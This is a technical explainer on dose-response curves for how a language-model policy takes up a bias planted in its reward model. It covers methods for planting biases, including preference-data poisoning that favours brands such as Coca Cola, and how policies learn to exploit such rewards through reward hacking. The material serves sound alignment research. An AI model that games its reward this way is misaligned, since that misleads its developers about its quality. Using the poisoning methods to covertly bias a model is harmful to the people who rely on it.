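# Dose-response curves for the uptake of a planted reward-model bias

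## What a planted bias is and what the curve measures

Developers often finish training a language model, the *policy*, by having a second model, the *reward model*, give each of its answers a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Reward models' scores often depend on features unrelated to quality, such as length or a particular phrase, and policies learn to produce these features along with the good qualities that the scores reward.

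A *planted bias* is an irrelevant preference that researchers deliberately put into the reward. Because they know what the bias is and how large it is, they can measure how much of it the policy picks up as training proceeds. Plotting this uptake against the amount of training gives a dose-response curve, a term borrowed from pharmacology.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models start from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and marks the better one, $y^+$, and the worse one, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores $r$ into a probability:

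$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit the reward model by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that fitting a reward model requires only rankings of pairs, not absolute scores. The rankings don't record why one answer was preferred, so if the better answers happen to contain a certain word more often, the model can learn to reward the word. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used this weakness in *Alignment Tampering* to push biases through training. Many developers now skip the fitting and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade answers against a written rubric. This judge also counts as a reward model because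 it does the same job in the training loop.

The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model before this training. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

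Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older way to climb this objective. It samples answers, compares each score with the prediction of a learned value estimate, and makes the tokens of better-than-predicted answers more likely. It also clips the updates, to limit how much one batch can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value estimate. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, eight for example, and standardizes their rewards $R_i$ within the group:

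$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Only comparisons within the group count, so a bonus that every answer in the group earns cancels out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without any training.

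### Why researchers plant a bias

Natural biases tend to be discovered late, and their size is then hard to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The audit shows the direction of the bias and its consistency across datasets, but not its strength. The company also thinks that later fine-tuning on model-written answers spread the habit further. Measuring how much of the rise the signal caused would require a second model that went through the same training without the signal.

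Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general reasons why natural biases resist study. True quality is usually unobservable, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the step at which the policy began to exploit them. Their remedy is to build the reward from two parts:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

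$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the score from an ordinary judge. The term $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the target feature, such as self-praise in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues log the two parts separately to see which one drives the total, and they run the same training with no bonus as a control. "Clean" means only that nobody added a bias, so the ordinary judge still has whatever quirks it came with.

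The control matters most when the planted bias is small. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented words or numbers. After 80 training steps, they tested whether the policy's preference had shifted toward that animal by comparing each run with a paired run whose judge favoured a different animal. The drift common to both runs had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the animal signal, so a single run would have shown mostly drift.

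### A brand bonus as the running example

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to the score of any answer that names a particular brand of coffee machine. The reference policy names the brand in 2% of its answers, and the scores of its answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 1-point bonus gives an answer that names the brand a 73% chance of winning a comparison with an otherwise equal answer that doesn't.

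The *bias rate*, the share of answers that show the bias (here, by naming the brand), rises from 2% before training to 30% after. The *uptake* is this rise of 28 percentage points. A control run without the bonus might end at 5%, for example because answers grew longer and mentioned more products. The bonus would then account for about 25 of the 28 points.

Researchers have run similar experiments with other planted biases. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that favoured a named entity, such as Coca Cola, to public preference datasets. They then trained the policy for three rounds, each time on the best of 32 sampled answers per prompt, and counted how often the top-ranked answer mentioned the entity in the intended tone. With the same algorithm, the rate for Coca Cola was at least 95% on one dataset when the intended tone was positive, but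 2.8% on the other when it was negative. The planted answers also went into the policy's own fine-tuning data, so the reward was not the only way the policy could learn the bias.

Hahm and colleagues planted a bias towards Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike without adding a bonus to the reward. They trained a starting policy to give better answers when it promoted the brands, then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human annotators. The reward model trained on those rankings favoured the brands, and best-of-n selection raised the rate of mentions for each brand.

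### Two quantities that could be called the dose

In pharmacology, a dose-response curve plots the response against the amount of a drug the subjects received. It shows the lowest dose with a detectable effect, how steeply the response rises, the level at which it flattens and the dose at which half the subjects respond. Each of these has a counterpart here. The response is the bias rate, the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. The half-response dose corresponds to the *onset step*, written t50, which is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers show the behaviour.

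"Dose" could mean the size of the bonus or the amount of training. *Planted strength* is how much extra reward the bias earns, in units of the reward's spread over the reference policy's answers. In the brand example, the bonus is 1 point and the spread is 2, so the planted strength is 0.5. *Optimization dose* is how hard the policy has been optimized, measured in training steps, KL divergence from the reference policy or, for best-of-n, the number of samples.

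Planted strength and optimization dose cannot substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues repeated some of their runs with the bonus size $\alpha$ set to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. A larger bonus strengthens the early push toward the biased behaviour, but its size hardly mattered once the behaviour had taken hold. For a bias toward a rigid answer format, prevalence rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps at every setting. A dose-response curve therefore holds planted strength fixed and plots uptake against optimization dose. A different planted strength or reward-model size requires a new curve.

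The analogy with drugs has limits. A trial usually gives different doses to different groups, whereas a training run passes through every step in sequence. Points along one run are therefore not independent, so a fair error bar needs several runs. The policy's answers also determine its exposure, since it earns the bonus only on answers that name the brand.

### Three shapes the curve might take

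A developer whose judge may be subtly biased must decide how long to train against it. The developer can watch the *proxy reward*, the score being optimized, but it rises whether answers are improving or merely naming more coffee machines. The developer can't plot the uptake curve because nobody has identified the bias. Planted biases can help show what such curves usually look like.

Uptake may level off. Brand mentions could climb from 2% to 20% and stay there, because the KL penalty balances the bonus or because most prompts have nothing to do with coffee. Further training then adds little bias, and the developer mainly needs to know how high the plateau is. It can be very high. Baumgärtner and colleagues saw some policies mention the target entity in almost every answer, even when it was irrelevant to the prompt.

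An accelerating curve makes early checks less reliable. GRPO gives a reason to expect acceleration at the start. If 2% of answers name the brand, spread evenly over prompts, about 85% of groups of eight contain no such answer, and the bonus has no effect in those groups. As mentions become more common, the bonus takes effect in more groups. In one run by Wang and colleagues, with a bonus for self-praise in answers to health questions, exploitation of the bias began at step 460. (They count exploitation as having begun once the gap between biased and clean scores and the frequency of the behaviour among top-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds, which is an easier test to meet than t50.) A developer who inspected that run at step 400 would have had little reason to stop it. Exploitation never began in two of their eight settings, and they suspect that those runs may have been too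 short.

The starting model is a poor guide to when reward exploitation will take off. *SimHack* (2026) tracks exploitation step by step across 325 training runs on coding tasks with an exploitable reward. These runs had no planted reward-model bias, but the behaviour is similar. The timing depended on the training recipe and chance as well as on the starting model's tendency to exploit the reward.

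Answer quality may also fall as the bias grows. To see this, researchers need a second curve on the same axis for the *gold reward*, the score that stands in for what people actually want. On an instruction-following benchmark, Wang and colleagues' policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after the control run, but 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. With a curve like this, the developer may do best to stop training while the proxy reward is still climbing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the same kind of reversal, called *overoptimization*, without a planted bias.

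A policy can take up a planted bias without its answers getting worse. In the main experiment by Hahm and colleagues, where the bias was a habit of using the word "AI", the bias rate rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under PPO while GPT-4.1 increasingly preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones. Bias and quality rose together because the researchers had tied the word to better answers from the start, a link that is absent when the bonus is for something unrelated to quality.

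These shapes can also occur together. A single run might start slowly, speed up, flatten near 100% and lose quality throughout, so a measurement that covers only part of the range can mislead. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have swept training steps, KL divergence and reward-model size together for one planted bias. The closest work covers parts of that grid, with different things planted:

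| Study | What the researchers planted | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A bonus for one stylistic feature | Training steps; three sizes of bonus |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Preference pairs that favour a named entity | Three rounds of best-of-n training; two reward-model sizes |
| Hahm and colleagues | A starting policy whose biased answers were also better | PPO and DPO training; best-of-n from 1 to 16 samples |
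| Kim and Choi | A judge's favourite animal | The judge model, including some larger ones, at a fixed 80 steps |
| Gao and colleagues | Nothing | KL divergence; reward-model size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters |

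## Planting a bias of known strength in the reward

A dose-response curve holds planted strength fixed, so experimenters must know that strength. They know it exactly if they add a bonus to the score themselves. If they plant the bias through preference data or a judge's instructions, they have to measure its strength afterwards.

### Ways to plant the bias

Adding a bonus to the score, as in the coffee-machine example, does not change the reward model itself. If the bonus is $\alpha$ points and the original score has a standard deviation of $s$ over the reference policy's answers, the planted strength is $\alpha/s$. The same bonus can therefore have different strengths on different data. Wang and colleagues used a bonus of 0.5 in their main runs on both an instruction-following and a health dataset. The planted strength of that bonus is 2 if the original scores have a standard deviation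 of 0.25, and 1 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

The detector that selects which answers get the bonus can be a text search for a brand name, or a language model if the feature is something like self-praise. Errors in the detector weaken the bias. If it flags 90% of the answers that have the feature and 5% of those that don't, having the feature raises the reward by 0.85$\alpha$ on average. A bonus is also cruder than most natural biases, because it adds the same amount to the reward for a recipe as for a letter of condolence.

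A biased reward model and an unbiased one can be blended under an adjustable weight $w$:

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{clean}} + w\,r_{\text{biased}}$$

Blending the scores of a clean and a biased reward model lets experimenters adjust a realistic, context-dependent bias without training a new model for every strength. Suppose that naming the brand raises the clean score by 0.2 points and the biased score by 1.0. At $w = 0.5$, it raises the blended score by 0.6. The spread of scores also changes, because the two models' disagreements partly cancel. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.5, the equal blend has a standard deviation of about 1.73. The bias strength is then 0.6 divided by 1.73, or about 0.35, which is slightly more than 0.3, the midpoint of the two models' strengths. Experimenters therefore need to recompute the spread at every weight.

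When the reward model is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, experimenters can write the preference into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each answer. A prompt is quick to write and can describe preferences that a text search would miss. But the strength of the bias depends on the wording, and the judge may apply the instruction unevenly or let it change how it scores other qualities. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their second judge only checks whether the feature is present.

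Fine-tuning is the other way to give a model a preference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, then checked which of several candidate measures best recovered those words. The same check would suit a judge, though this model was not one, because fine-tuning sets the direction of a preference more reliably than its size.

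Altering the preference data comes closest to how biases enter reward models in practice. Experimenters can flip the labels on existing comparisons or add new ones in which the better answer always has the feature. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out the effect of a flip. If the score is a weighted sum of features $\psi$, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss by

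$$\psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)$$

whatever the reward model's current weights. The experimenters thus know how hard each flip pushes, but not where the fit will settle. The effect on the policy is harder still to predict, because it also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

Each added comparison changes the reward model less as the model learns the preference. Its gradient includes the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap the model already gives the pair. The factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.12 when the gap is 2. Doubling the number of biased comparisons should therefore less than double the bias, at least after the reward model has begun to learn it.

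### How little biased data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted preferences for bold text and for lists. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers graded by GPT-4, and deleted every sample that contained the format. They then added pairs of otherwise identical answers, with the formatted version marked as the better one. After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on 200 pairs per format:

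| Share of added biased pairs | Formatted answer preferred: bold | Formatted answer preferred: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The largest share in the bold column, 0.70%, amounts to about 500 pairs at most. With 200 test pairs, each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points. The later steps in the list column could therefore be noise, but the jump from 66% to 88% for bold text is too large to be noise.

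The same amount of data affects the two format preferences differently. The preference for lists appeared almost at once and then grew slowly, as the shrinking gradient would suggest. The preference for bold text grew slowly and then jumped, which the gradient alone doesn't explain. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a log-linear effect in PoisonBench, a benchmark of tampered preference data, where each doubling of the tampered share adds about the same amount to the effect. The list results fit that description better than the bold results do. In either case, knowing that 0.7% of the data was poisoned tells a reader little about the strength of the planted bias.

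Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both biases, planted with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. It preferred bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. The starting policy was a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text:

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one batch of labelled answers | 4.2% | 44.8% |
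| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO in three rounds with fresh answers | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Algorithms that sample fresh answers during training raised the bias rate most. Once a policy begins to use bold text, it produces more bold answers in the next round, and the reward model favours them, whereas DPO on a single batch can learn only from the few bold answers in that batch. After its first round on 20,000 prompts, the multi-round policy was about as biased as the single-batch policy trained on 60,000 prompts.

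Best-of-n had a milder effect. The researchers used a different Llama-3-8B policy that already used a lot of formatting. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Zhang and colleagues planted biases only for bold text and lists. For emojis, they measured the preferences of existing models. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with emojis in 73.5% of pairs and rated the rest as ties, while the open reward model FsfairX favoured it in only 15%.

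### Measuring planted strength with matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias as the average score difference over such pairs:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big]$$

Dividing $g$ by $s$, the standard deviation of the reward over the reference policy's answers, gives the bias in the same units as planted strength. Experimenters should also report the preference rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the bias scores higher.

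The preference rate measures how consistent the bias is, while the bias's strength is the mean score gap divided by the reward's standard deviation. A bonus of 0.01 points would give a preference rate of 100% on perfectly matched pairs, yet its strength would be only 0.005 on a reward with a standard deviation of 2. A raw gap can also mislead, because the same gap is a weaker bias on a reward with a larger standard deviation. On pairs for 1,000 new prompts, Hahm and colleagues' reward model preferred the version containing the word "AI" 76.9% of the time, with mean scores of 5.84 for that version and 5.23 for the other. That gap of 0.61 would be a strength of about 0.3 if the standard deviation were 2, and about 0.6 if it were 1.

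Making the pairs is most of the work. A language model that inserts a brand name may also lengthen the answer or tidy its prose, and the reward model may be responding to those changes instead. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy have a model rewrite the sampled answer twice, once with the feature and once without, so that both versions share the rewriter's style. They ask for minimal edits that keep length and content roughly constant, and they use rewriters from three companies to check that the result doesn't depend on which model does the rewriting. For a brand bias, experimenters must also choose what the answer without the brand says instead. Comparison with an answer that names a rival brand tests for a preference between brands, while comparison with one that says only "a coffee machine" also picks up any preference for being specific.

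Suppose experimenters plant the coffee-machine bias through preference data and make 200 matched pairs from the reference policy's answers. They also train a control reward model on data without the planted preference. Both models' rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points over the reference policy's answers.

| | Brand version preferred | Mean score gap | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
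| Planted reward model | 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Control reward model | 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The planted strength is the difference, 0.4, because a gap of 0.1 was there without planting. If the score gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs, each mean gap has a standard error of about 0.11 points. If the two measurements are independent, the 95% interval for the planted strength is roughly 0.25 to 0.55. With only 200 pairs, the experimenters could not reliably tell a planted strength of 0.4 from 0.5.

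The overall standard deviation of the scores includes variation between prompts, because some prompts get low scores whatever the policy writes. GRPO and best-of-n compare only answers to the same prompt. If the standard deviation is 2 points overall but 1.2 within a prompt, the 1.0-point gap is 0.5 standard deviations overall and 0.83 within a prompt. Reporting both figures makes results easier to compare across studies.

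### A recall test with injected biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used planted biases to test a method for discovering unknown ones. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that may raise the reward model's score. The method tests each proposed feature on matched pairs, keeps those that raise the reward model's score but lower a stronger judge's rating, and generates variations on them. The method found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, tends to reward triple spaces between words.

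To see what the method might miss, the researchers injected three biases that a text search can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They made two copies of one reward model's scores and, when the feature was present, added a fixed amount to one copy and subtracted it from the other. They also added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a score. The test covered only the first step, in which the language model proposes features.

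For the "Sure" bias, the language model still proposed relevant features when the noise was large compared with the bias. The feature's frequency in the sampled answers mattered more than the noise level. Detection worked best when many answers had the feature and many lacked it, and worst when the feature was very rare or nearly universal. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible because a feature absent from every sampled answer can't affect the scores. Likewise, a policy learning from its own samples gets no reward signal about a feature that never appears in them.

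### Why the experiment needs an unplanted control

Reward models have strong preferences before anyone plants one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without deleting the formatted samples, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, which made it at least as biased as the reward models they had planted a bias in. The planted effect was visible only because they deleted the formatted samples first. Even after that deletion, the reward model with no added pairs preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs. Another model trained after similar deletion preferred it in 49.0%, so part of the excess over 50% may be chance.

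Zhang and colleagues' policy results need a control for the same reason. They also measured a published policy that other developers had trained from the same starting model in several rounds of DPO. Its reward model had no planted bias, but the policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% for the policy trained with the biased reward model. The published policy is not a proper control because its reward model had learned from more preference data. Still, given its result, we can't safely attribute the whole rise from 0.37% to 26.9% to the planted pairs.

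*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of many natural biases besides formatting, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace. Any of them could change the policy during the experiment.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each one score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

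Those ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

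The evidence covers only one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, but it is enough to rule out using a reward model with a different base as the control. The two models would differ in inherited values as well as in the planted bias. A good control has the same base model, data and training settings. If the bias is a bonus added to the reward, the control is the same reward without the bonus. If the bias is planted through extra training pairs, experimenters can give the control the same pairs and choose the "better" answer in each by a coin flip. Both reward models then train on the same texts, but only the biased one can learn a consistent preference from them.

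### When a planted bias misleads

A correlation between the bias and answer quality can raise the bias rate even if the reward model doesn't favour the bias. The four outside reward models that Hahm and colleagues tested all preferred the version without "AI" in matched pairs. Best-of-n selection with these models still raised the share of answers containing the word, because the policy's "AI" answers were better in other ways. Matched pairs can't reveal this effect because they hold quality constant. When the researchers trained a policy whose two kinds of answer were about equally good, the bias rate did not rise with n. A slight quality advantage for the "AI" answers raised it from 11.0% to 33.2% at n = 16.

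Experimenters can look for such a correlation in the policy's early answers. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, before the policy had begun to exploit any of the biases. The ratio compares the odds of seeing the biased feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones, and a value of 1 means no association. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other, and exploitation began after more than 450 steps. For favoured words and blessing phrases, it was between 0.91 and 1.09, and exploitation began within about 120 steps. Six runs with different features can't establish the cause, but they suggest that two biases with the same bonus can produce quite different curves if one accompanies good answers.

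The reference policy may also almost never show the bias. If 1 answer in 100,000 names the brand, a run that samples 50,000 answers has about a 61% chance of never earning the bonus, unless the rate rises for some other reason. Wang and colleagues suspect rarity in the two settings where their policy never took up the bias. One was a preference for blessing phrases in the instruction-following data. The policy wrote such phrases in 98.67% of trials when asked to, so inability is an unlikely explanation. If rarity is the cause, a flat uptake curve doesn't show that the policy resists the bias. Experimenters can guard against the problem by measuring the bias rate before training and choosing a feature that already appears occasionally.

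Finally, planted strength can change while the policy trains. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists on how-to questions but not on a broad mixture of prompts. A preference that varies with context may grow or fade as the policy's answers change. The effect of a fixed bonus can also change, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose half the answers in a group name the brand and get the 1-point bonus. If the other parts of the score have a standard deviation of 2, the bonus is worth about 0.49 after standardization. If the answers become more alike and that standard deviation falls to 0.5, the bonus is worth about 1.41. Experimenters should therefore repeat the matched-pair check on answers from several saved versions of the policy and record the reward's standard deviation at each one.

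## Choosing the horizontal axis: training steps, KL divergence or best-of-n

The apparent shape of an uptake curve depends on which measure of optimization dose is on the horizontal axis. Suppose uptake reaches 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400, while the KL divergence from the reference policy reaches 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats. Uptake is a straight line when plotted against steps but seems to level off when plotted against KL, because the first nat adds 5 points and the last seven nats add only 5 more.

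The KL values in this example grow with the square of the step count. Gao and colleagues found roughly that pattern in 2022 when they trained policies without a KL penalty. The practice of plotting a reward's side effects against optimization dose comes largely from their study.

### The 2022 experiment

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores along the way. The KL penalty was zero in every PPO run except those meant to study the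 penalty.

The proxies had no planted bias, so they were wrong only where they had failed to learn the gold model's preferences. The same plot layout works for a planted bias, with uptake added to the vertical axis.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward $R$:

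$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

The coefficients with subscripts are fitted constants, unrelated to the bonus $\alpha$ and the penalty weight $\beta$. They vary with the size of the reward model. $R$ is zero for the reference policy, and one unit of $R$ is one standard deviation of the gold score.

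Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. With subscripts omitted, the condition is $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
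| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain would be gone at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the peak is at about 20 nats and the gain is gone at about 148. A training run can reach 148 nats much more easily than best-of-n can draw 24 million samples.

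The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They checked the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each curve and comparing it with the rest. This second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. It is therefore not a reliable description of a bias at small distances, where the onset may lie.

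### Training steps

Training steps are easy to count, and developers choose when to stop a run in steps. The onset step t50 is also defined on this axis. But the same number of steps can move two policies by very different amounts.

*Closing the Loop (2026)* gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning on looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In one successful run on school math problems, KL rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In four other runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, KL was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. If these four runs had included a planted bias, a flat uptake curve would have shown only that the policy had barely trained.

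The quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw has a plausible explanation. For small changes, KL is approximately quadratic in how far the model's parameters have moved, an approximation that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the parameters, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the policy's distribution is to changes in each direction. If every update points in the same direction, $\delta$ grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL grows with its square. If the updates point in random directions, $\delta$ grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and KL grows linearly. Quadratic growth in KL therefore suggests that the updates consistently point in one direction. When KL grows this way, $d$ is proportional to the number of steps, so plots against either one have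 the same shape.

### KL divergence

The best argument for KL as an axis comes from Gao and colleagues' runs with different KL penalties. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. These runs therefore share one gold-reward curve on a KL axis, while each would have its own on a step axis. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

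Uptake at a given KL may depend on the penalty. At the same KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. A planted bias is part of the proxy reward, so a penalized run could also show more of it. Experimenters who want to pool runs with different penalties should first check that their uptake curves coincide.

KL works poorly for comparing methods. PPO needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and it also reached overoptimization at a higher KL. Best-of-n only chooses among the reference policy's own answers, so its KL grows roughly with $\log n$. In PPO, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so the changes build up. At a KL of 10 nats, a best-of-n policy has therefore been optimized much more strongly for reward than a PPO policy.

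Gao and colleagues give two general reasons for this warning. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which adds KL without raising either score. A small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal at little cost in KL. The coffee-machine bias shows how little. If a policy goes from naming the brand in 2% of its answers to naming it in 30%, and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

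$$0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.02} + 0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.98} \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

A tight KL budget would leave plenty of room for this bias.

### Proxy reward

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another measure of optimization, since both methods directly maximize it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to match best-of-n, but then peaked at a higher gold reward.

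A planted bias complicates the use of proxy reward as the horizontal axis because that reward includes the bonus. With a 1-point bonus, an uptake of 28 percentage points raises the average reward by 0.28 points, so a plot of uptake against total reward partly plots uptake against itself. If the bonus is added separately to the reward model's score, experimenters can subtract it and use the rest. If the bias is inside a trained reward model, the nearest substitute is the score from the unbiased control model.

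### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. Experimenters estimate it from samples instead. They draw answers from the current policy on a fixed set of prompts, score each token under both models, add up the differences in log-probability over the answer, and average over answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

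The samples must come from the policy, since samples from the reference policy would estimate a different divergence. If the sums have a standard deviation of 4 nats across answers, 256 independent answers give a standard error of 0.25 nats.

Other methods of estimating KL are less noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared several on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sampled answer for each of 512 prompts, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Their method cut the standard deviation to 0.11. At each position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the sampled token. The models have already produced those distributions, so this adds little computation.

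A popular correction did much worse in the same test. It adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) - 1$ to each log-ratio, a term that averages zero in theory and keeps every estimate from going negative. The corrected estimate was 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio becomes enormous for the occasional answer that the reference policy finds likely and the trained policy finds very unlikely. Most GRPO software applies the correction token by token, where the ratios are less extreme, but the plain sum and the exact per-token version are still better choices for the plot.

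Many training logs also report KL as an average over tokens instead of a sum. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the GRPO objective with the KL estimate divided by the length of each answer. An average of 0.05 nats per token amounts to 10 nats for a 200-token answer and 20 nats for a 400-token answer. If a policy learns to write answers twice as long, the KL for whole answers can double while the logged average stays constant.

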